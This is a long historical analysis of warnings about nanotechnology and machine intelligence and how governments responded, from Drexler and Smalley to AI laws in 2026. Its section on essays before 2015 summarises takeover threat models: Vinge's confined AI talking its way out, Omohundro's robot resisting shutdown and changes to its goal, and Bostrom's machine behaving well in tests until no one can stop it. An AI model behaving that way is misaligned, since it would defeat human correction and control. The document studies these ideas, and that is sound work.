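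Drexler eventually gave up the word "nanotechnology" and called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it from everything else that now went by that name.

### Drexler against Smalley

The most prominent scientist to reject assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He had also campaigned for a national programme of nanotechnology research. He raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was that an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

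Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the full exchange on 1 December. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing would have to hold them.

Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that water would ruin. If Drexler meant some equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley added, chemists had failed for centuries to find it. Drexler said that he meant a factory with conveyors and computer-controlled arms instead of a liquid, and that holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley countered that pushing two molecules together usually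 produces the wrong reaction, and that very few products could be made reliably this way.

Smalley had shown that the chemistry was much harder than the talk of factories suggested, but not that it was impossible. Drexler had answered the objection about fingers without explaining how anyone would build the first assembler arm. Readers of *Chemical & Engineering News* could reasonably have concluded that assemblers might be possible but would not be built soon.

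They would also have learned that Smalley, as Baum reports, believed speculation about the dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler quoted him as saying that nobody should let this "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology", and that the Initiative should go forward. In his final letter, Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of frightening children. He plainly wanted the chemistry to come out the way it did, though that doesn't count against his chemical arguments.

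### The 2003 act and its one-off study

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) two days after the exchange appeared. The act wrote the programme into law and authorised almost $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Less than one per cent of this, about $25 million, was for the EPA. The act legally required the government to promote research but did not restrict what anyone could build.

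It also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to carry out two one-time studies. The first would determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a technically feasible way to manufacture things. This was an odd question because chemists and manufacturers already used self-assembly, in which molecules jostle about in a liquid until matching shapes stick together. Drexler had proposed replacing the jostling with mechanical control. A contributor to the Foresight Institute's website relayed the complaint that Congress had commissioned a study of the wrong thing and left out molecular manufacturing.

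The complaint was only partly right. The second study was to assess the need for standards or guidelines on responsible development. The subjects the act listed for it included "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into the environment, which is in effect the grey goo scenario.

The committee that did the work also interpreted its first task broadly. It quickly agreed that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices, and went on to consider machines that could build complicated products with molecular precision. It explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough for these because the process cannot correct its own mistakes, so the chance of a fatal error rises with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-1,000 chance of being misplaced, about 37 per cent of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects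 with 10,000 parts will be. Complex products therefore need a control system, as factories and living cells have.

The National Research Council was careful in assessing Drexler's ideas. His arguments used accepted science, but almost nobody had demonstrated the key steps in a laboratory. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, though the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957. The committee concluded that the eventual speed, error rate and efficiency of Drexler's systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that might settle the matter.

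In the second study, the committee wrote that its analysis of responsible development had concentrated on current research into environment, health and safety, which in practice meant the toxicity of small particles. Congress has since changed the programme's regular reviews from every three years to every four, and the programme's specific funding authorisations ended with the 2008 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

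### From goo to particles

In *The Big Down* (2003), the Canadian campaigning organisation ETC Group called on governments to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, a term he later denied having used. In June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology.

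Their report, *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It also found no need to ban the production of nanoparticles. But it recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, because a material that is harmless in larger pieces may behave differently when its particles are small enough to enter the body's cells. It also recommended a research programme on toxicity. The National Research Council notes that the government, in its first response, agreed that more research was needed but gave no plan for doing it.

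Some evidence of harm already existed. Two research teams had put carbon nanotubes, hollow fibres of pure carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats, and both found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot. These were animal experiments with impure samples, and the council warned against drawing conclusions about people from them. But workers were already handling the fibres. Federal agencies planned to spend $38.5 million on research into possible harm in fiscal 2006, while the campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year.

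No country adopted the ETC Group's moratorium. Governments instead added to their existing laws on chemicals, cosmetics and food.

| Rule | Applied from | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| EU cosmetics regulation | 2013 | Companies notify the European Commission six months before selling most products that contain nanomaterials, and mark the ingredient "(nano)" on the label |
| EU food rules | 2014 and 2018 | The same label on food ingredients, and official approval before engineered nanomaterials may be sold as food |
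| EU chemicals law (REACH) | 2020 | Companies registering a chemical describe each nanoscale form separately and supply safety data for it |
| US review of new chemicals | 2008 | EPA treats carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so makers notify it before production, and it can require protective equipment or limit uses |
| US reporting rule | 2017 | Makers of other nanoscale chemicals report once to EPA on quantities, uses, exposure and any known hazards |

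The European rules are stricter than the American ones. In the United States, a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the market does not count as new just because its particles are smaller, so for many materials the 2017 rule only requires companies to report information. The recommended American limit for carbon nanotubes in workplace air is not binding. Still, most of these rules belong at step five of the outcome scale, and they address a danger that neither Drexler nor Joy had emphasised. The response to the machines they had warned about reached step two, because Congress ordered a study, and arguably step three, if the Foresight Institute's guidelines count as a norm even though nobody was able to break them.

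### Was the warning suppressed or rightly discounted?

Drexler's supporters have a plausible explanation for this. Scientists and companies wanted the money and grey goo was bad publicity, so the Initiative's promoters kept the exciting part of his vision and declared the frightening part impossible. Smalley's own words and the programme's definition of nanotechnology both support this explanation.

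But funding cannot be the whole explanation, because toxic nanoparticles were also bad publicity, and they threatened products that companies were already selling, whereas grey goo threatened only a reputation. If the promoters had simply wanted to suppress bad news, they should have resisted the toxicologists at least as hard as they resisted Drexler. Instead, the agencies paid for the toxicology. Regulators could test particles on rats and fit them into existing laws, but they could do neither with an assembler. Drexler probably met more scorn partly because a doomsday machine discredits a whole field, while a toxic particle discredits one product, but this difference is a weaker explanation for the absence of rules.

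Drexler's change of mind also favours the second reading. In December 2003 he told Smalley that the factories he envisaged would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The following year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A factory could make the parts for another factory without any part being able to survive outdoors, just as machine tools can make other machine tools. They argued that a runaway replicator would have to be designed deliberately, with great effort and no commercial reward. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In October 2004 the Foresight Institute revised its guidelines to say that the technology did not need self-replication, although it still considered assemblers worth planning for.

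This refutes most of Joy's case about accidents. His timetable was also wrong, since nobody had built an assembler by 2020. But his concern about deliberate misuse was not refuted, and Drexler continued to regard misuse as a serious danger. In the same letter to Smalley, he wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. Nobody knows whether weapons based on molecular manufacturing are possible, so it would be wrong to call the whole warning a false alarm.

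The fear of grey goo may have accidentally done some good by bringing forward official advice on nanoparticles, perhaps by a few years. Drexler and Joy had helped to make the British government want advice on nanotechnology. It commissioned its inquiry amid a fuss about self-replicating machines, but the inquiry made recommendations about particles. Toxicologists would probably have raised the alarm over nanotubes anyway, because long thin fibres in the lungs reminded them of asbestos.

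Officials were right not to halt a broad field of research because of a machine that no one knew how to build. But they had much less excuse for letting two men argue in a trade magazine over whether it could be built, when a few well-chosen experiments would have cost a tiny fraction of $3.7 billion.

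## Essays on machine intelligence before 2015 and what they built

Bill Joy feared intelligent robots as well as self-copying ones, but warnings about intelligent machines are much older. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule over people and proposed, perhaps not entirely seriously, that humanity should destroy them all. His warning is the earliest in lukeprog's (2012) timeline of such arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Unlike Butler, most of the scientists who took up the subject in the next century did not call for any action.

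### Machines that learn

The mathematician Alan Turing had worked out the basic principles of the computer before the Second World War. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, he argued that a machine could imitate a human mind closely if it learned from experience. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and giving it to a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its workings but had two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would keep an index of its past choices and their results, and consult it before choosing again. Developers now train AI systems partly with numerical rewards, which serve the same purpose as Turing's keys.

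Turing turned to the consequences only in the last paragraph of "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951). Once machines began to think, he believed, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not propose any response.

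In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that because people built a machine, they can always step in. He cited a working IBM checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. People can step in only if they know that something is going wrong, and a machine that works much faster than they can follow may finish before they find out. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

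Wiener argued that if nobody can correct a machine in time, its makers have to get its purpose right at the start. He wrote that it must be the purpose "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example was a machine that learned from war games when to launch nuclear missiles. If the rules of the game defined victory badly, the machine might win on points but let the country be destroyed.

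Wiener first gave the argument as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It was then printed in *Science*, which would also print the biologists' letter fourteen years later. He could have asked the Pentagon to keep learning machines away from missile launches, a decision it could have made on its own, but he ended by urging scientists to use their imagination. He had earlier considered the labour unions, which could at least bargain over automation, and had found their officials "totally unprepared" for the larger questions. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces the passage.

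### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, supplied the argument that most later writers built on. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

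Good's definition implies that the machine can improve on itself, but not that the improvement will be explosive. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will take less than two years in total. If each takes twice as long, because the easiest improvements were made first, ten redesigns will take 1,023 years. People who accept every step of Good's argument can therefore still disagree about whether to worry.

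Good also did not write the paper as a warning. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reports that the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good changed his mind late in life. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

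Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already reached much the same conclusion about competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he gave the name "Singularity" to the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and human forecasts become useless. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

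Vinge considered two safeguards. One was to confine the machine and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who thought a million times more slowly, and argued that a prisoner with years to prepare each remark would eventually talk his way out. The other was to build in rules of behaviour, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so rivals would prefer unrestricted versions. He thought competition would defeat laws too, because even if every government feared such machines, a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

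A NASA official who believed Vinge's argument would have had no reason to write a regulation. But competition is a weaker obstacle to regulation than Vinge thought. Chemical companies also competed, and DuPont came to favour a treaty on CFCs partly because the treaty would bind its European rivals. Competition defeats a rule when the parties can't check on one another or punish cheating, and Vinge did not examine whether they could.

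### From online essays to Oxford

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He originally meant to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but he came to think that nobody knew how to build one safely. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he argued that people wrongly picture an AI as a kind of person, who would be grateful or resentful. He thought an AI might have almost any goal, and that even if the goal had nothing to do with human beings, the AI could use up what they need to live. He distrusted plans that required the whole world to cooperate and preferred a technical solution that a small group could find. Accordingly, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents reducing the risk as the institute's own task.

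In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine with a harmless goal might still cause harm. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has reasons to get more computing power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. The argument applies only to machines that plan ahead and pursue a goal consistently, and critics have mostly questioned whether real systems would do so.

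Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, drew these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that good behaviour in tests might prove little, because a machine that was still weak could work out that cooperating until nobody could stop it would serve its goals better. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) found the book clearer and more rigorous than anything before it.

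| Text | Audience | What the author asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Radio listeners | Nothing |
| Wiener, 1960 | Scientists | That they imagine where new techniques may lead |
| Good, 1965 | Computer scientists | Early construction of the machine |
| Vinge, 1993 | A NASA-sponsored symposium | More attention to tools that extend human intelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2008 | Online readers, donors and students of global risk | Research on giving AI safe goals |
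| Omohundro, 2008 | AI researchers | Careful design |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Academics and general readers | Research on control, and a commitment to use superintelligence for everyone's benefit |

None of these texts contains a request to a named body that an outsider could have confirmed was met a year later. Good came closest in 1970, when he wrote that somebody should start an association to consider the implications and that he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In the passage, which lukeprog quotes, Good didn't name anyone who might start the association.

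From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the AI research at leading American universities. It could have attached conditions to its money, or at least paid a few people to think about Wiener's problem. By 2015 companies were funding much of the leading work themselves, so the agency had far less influence over it.

### The profession's answer

AI researchers gave their most formal reply in 2008 and 2009, through a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel's published remit names Good and Vinge. It covered the possible loss of human control over computers, and whether to draw up guidelines for research or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The panel had 25 members, all prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden, but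 none of the people whose warnings it was examining.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the association's president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared the hopes around superintelligence to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven. He also felt that the profession would eventually have to make some statement because so many people were worried.

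The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, which the chairs chose partly for its association with the biologists. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people estimate its likelihood.

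The chairs said their situation differed from that of 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, whereas AI researchers were often disappointed by their field's progress.

That was a fair description of AI in 2009, but slow progress only delays a dangerous machine and doesn't make it safe. The panel advised sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but the interim report contains few reasons besides slow progress and no reply to Good or Omohundro. Not everyone shared this comfort. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, expected computers to outthink people eventually and thought it could happen within a couple of decades, according to the blog post *The Singularity* (2009).

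Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposing sides become entrenched. Horvitz followed this advice in his own way. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a Stanford University programme that grew out of the panel, with a standing committee and a new report every five years for a century. Because the programme is a lasting body, it belongs at step four of the outcome scale, read literally. But the committee can't require anything of anyone, and it produces research, which belongs at step two. Loss of control is one of the study's eighteen suggested topics. Horvitz expected delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced.

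### Institutes, donors and an open letter

The essays influenced private donors more than AI researchers. By 2014 the Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom was directing Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, and Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which aimed to bring together AI researchers and people worried about AI.

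The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes a meeting of leading AI researchers with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Biologists had let the press into their meeting at Asilomar, but the Puerto Rico organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. The organisers wanted researchers to be able to discuss a slightly disreputable subject candidly.

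An open letter followed within days. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and nearly 7,000 by the time AAAI's magazine printed it. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists at least eight members of the 2009 panel among the signers, including both chairs. The signers recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not ask any government or company to stop or change anything. This mildness helps explain the long list of names, since even people who thought superintelligence was centuries away could comfortably sign.

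The research did get money. Elon Musk gave $10 million (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*), and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. Reviewers read almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). The largest known beneficiaries were old allies, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, which received £1 million between them (Oxford Martin School, 2015, *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*).

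In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a follow-up meeting at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. CSER attended (CSER, 2017). Participants voted on a list of principles and kept the 23 that had at least 90 per cent support. One says that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict control. A third adopts Bostrom's idea that superintelligence should benefit everyone. The meeting resembled the biologists' up to the vote. The NIH turned the biologists' statement into rules, but nobody in 2017 had the power to do the same with the principles. The California legislature endorsed them the following year in a non-binding resolution, and they remain at step three.

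### Did the warnings help to start AI companies?

All three founders of DeepMind, the London company Google had bought a year earlier, signed the 2015 letter, as did both founders of a smaller AI company called Vicarious and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever also signed, and in December 2015 they helped found OpenAI. The signatures prove little about motives, because DeepMind was already more than four years old and a company can sign a harmless letter to help its reputation.

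Before co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that ended by discussing the dangers. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis used the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, to approach Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

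In 2023 Altman went further and wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, and founders like to say their companies exist to prevent a disaster. The email deserves more weight because Altman wrote it privately, before OpenAI existed, as an argument for creating the company.

Similar companies might have formed without the essays. Neural networks were improving quickly by 2012, and Google had its own research team and plenty of money. The warnings more plausibly affected who entered the field, how early, and what they said their purpose was. Even so, this effect was large compared with the intended one. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges at its launch, more than a hundred times the $7 million in safety grants that year, though it collected much less. Tallinn paid for part of the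 Puerto Rico conference, but he also invested early in DeepMind. In 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with safety as their stated purpose.

Good and Vinge told readers that the first superhuman machine would be the most powerful invention in history, and Vinge added that nobody could prevent it. These claims unintentionally gave capable, ambitious readers who believed them, and who trusted themselves more than their rivals, a reason to build the machine first. Rowland and Molina's warning created no such incentive, because nobody gains by being the first to destroy the ozone layer. Drexler's warning about nanotechnology gave readers the same incentive as Good and Vinge's, but nobody knew how to build an assembler.

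### Fifty years without a rule

Between Good's paper and the Puerto Rico conference, no government made a rule about machines escaping human control. The authors' low standing can't explain governments' early inaction, because Wiener was among the best-known mathematicians in America. Low standing does fit the AAAI panel well. Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that the warnings came from outside AI and struck members as too alarmist. By 2015 the signers included Stephen Hawking and the presidents of two international AI societies, and governments still made no rule.

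Predicting distant dates weakened the warnings more, especially once those dates had passed. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. Vinge admitted in 1993 that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years. Even supporters of the 2015 letter thought the danger was distant. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) took comfort from surveys in which most experts expected human-level AI to be at least decades away.

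Some of the forecasts have held up better than their reputation suggests. Wiener's friends expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and the program Belle reached it in 1983. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a computer might beat the world's best Go player in about a decade, but DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, two years later. Vinge's forecast period runs until 2030. Good's explosion would begin with AI systems doing AI research, and in late 2026 they already do a growing share of it, though people still direct the work and no machine far surpasses them at everything.

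Distance alone doesn't prevent action. The worst ozone loss that Molina and Rowland predicted was also decades away, but its cause was already present in factories and spray cans that an agency could regulate. For most of the period before 2015, no machine could see or hear reliably, let alone escape. Selman thinks many of his colleagues became more concerned because computers began to recognise images and speech within about five years of the panel. The eight panel members' signatures are only weak evidence for this, because the panel had already favoured more research in 2009.

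Working systems drew people's attention but did not make clear what to do. Selman's slides describe a field with "no consensus on what should be done". He points out that the biologists could contain their experiments and keep working, and that they were themselves among those at risk. An AI researcher could support a ban on autonomous weapons, but the techniques behind them also steer cars and recognise faces. The White House took the same view of when and how to act in October 2016, when its report on the future of AI concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

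Of these explanations, the lack of a complete remedy best accounts for the absence of rules, but it does not justify doing nothing. In 2009 the AAAI panel asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave, which any national science agency could have made a priority at little cost. Money for keeping AI "robust and beneficial" did not come until 2015, when Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a grants programme. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, could still call it the first of its kind.

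## Warnings about AI since 2023: many responses, few binding rules

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could pass a bar exam and write working software. People who feared intelligent machines could now point to a real example, and some of the most prominent warnings came from the companies building them. Governments responded far more than they had to the earlier warnings from Good and Bostrom. They held summits, founded institutes, collected pledges and passed some laws. But the laws mostly require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to describe their precautions and report accidents, and few let officials stop a dangerous model.

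The table pairs each of the four most prominent warnings with the firmest later response to the same danger. It does not show whether the warning caused the response.

| Warning | What the warners wanted | Firmest response that followed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months, by every laboratory, to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Debate | 1 |
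| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | A British government institute that tests models | 4 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for international tools to slow AI development | Draft bills, one of which would limit the pace | 1 |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Public attention to the danger | A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies | 3 |

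### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting of 2015, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* eight days after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly stop on their own.

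Anyone could have checked whether the laboratories paused. But they had no common funder, no government could readily halt the training of a model, and hardly anyone who ran a leading laboratory had signed the letter. In 1974, by contrast, the scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments would have to observe it themselves. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail, so the company was probably following its own schedule rather than responding to the letter. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, thought the letter distracted people from the harm existing systems were doing.

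The closest thing to a halt came when a regulator used a power it already had. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. The regulator was concerned about privacy and children, not about losing control of AI.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not ask any particular person or institution to act. Judging by the response to Wiener's and Good's warnings, the statement should have led to no action.

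### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had met the three chief executives the week before. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit. On 26 October he read the extinction statement aloud in a speech announcing a government AI Safety Institute, which is unusually plain evidence that a warning influenced a head of government. The government had already promised £100 million in April for the taskforce that became the institute, so the statement did not start the process. But the taskforce was partly meant to make Britain competitive in AI, and the warnings probably helped turn it towards extreme risks.

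The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has outlasted a change of government and is a standing body, which puts it at step four. Like the Stanford programme that Eric Horvitz founded, it cannot compel anyone, so it can test a company's model only if the company hands the model over. But it employs specialists who examine the systems themselves, and no earlier warning about AI had led to that.

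At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts were more interested in investment than in safety, the summits' original subject. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

### An American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The reporting requirement was an enforceable condition, at step four, and it needed no vote in Congress. Bruce Reed, a Biden aide, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added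 to the president's worries.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new policy as an effort to win an AI race, above all against China, by removing regulation the administration considered burdensome. The administration kept the US counterpart of the British institute, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing the word "safety" from its name.

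Like Biden's order, the NIH's conditions for recombinant DNA research were set without a statute, and they have been in force for fifty years, so an executive rule can last. But the NIH was setting terms for its own grants, with the support of many of the scientists it funded, whereas any later president could revoke Biden's order.

### Laws in Europe and three American states

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models. ChatGPT made that gap obvious. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the law replied publicly to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy later tried to replace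 those rules with self-regulation but failed.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models by size, regardless of whether their use was risky. He appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency instead, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings, and protects employees who report dangers.

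New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *We’re in the dumbest timeline* that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's text with California's, word for word. She signed a version close to California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with what Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest framework in the country.

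| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers document general-purpose models. For the most powerful, they also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties in effect since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework, and a risk report before each release. They report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
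| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | Enacted 2026 |

All four are binding law, which puts them at step five. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, confirms that the EU's duties for general-purpose models came into effect on schedule while negotiators were still discussing delays to other parts of the act. The European law goes furthest because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company could publish an honest account of a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply fully with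 the California law.

Even so, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, though such an order cannot repeal a state statute. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May 2026 that opponents of regulation, by blocking every federal rule for a year, had encouraged states to write their own. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California officials proposed going much further in November 2026, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

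### June 2026: export controls on released models

The strongest action any American official has taken against an AI model came from the Trump administration, which opposed regulating AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has licensing in practice.

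Export control is a good example of a lever because officials could use it on AI without a new law. Congress had already given the executive branch that power to protect national security, with weapons and sensitive technology in mind. None of the four warnings in the table included a request to the Commerce Department.

It is harder to say how firm the result is. If developers now routinely wait for official approval because they remember the nineteen days without two models, then what companies must do has changed lastingly, and the arrangement belongs at step four. The nineteen days alone are not such a change. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Companies and the public therefore can't easily know what a model has to pass, and a later official could drop the practice without announcing it.

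### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

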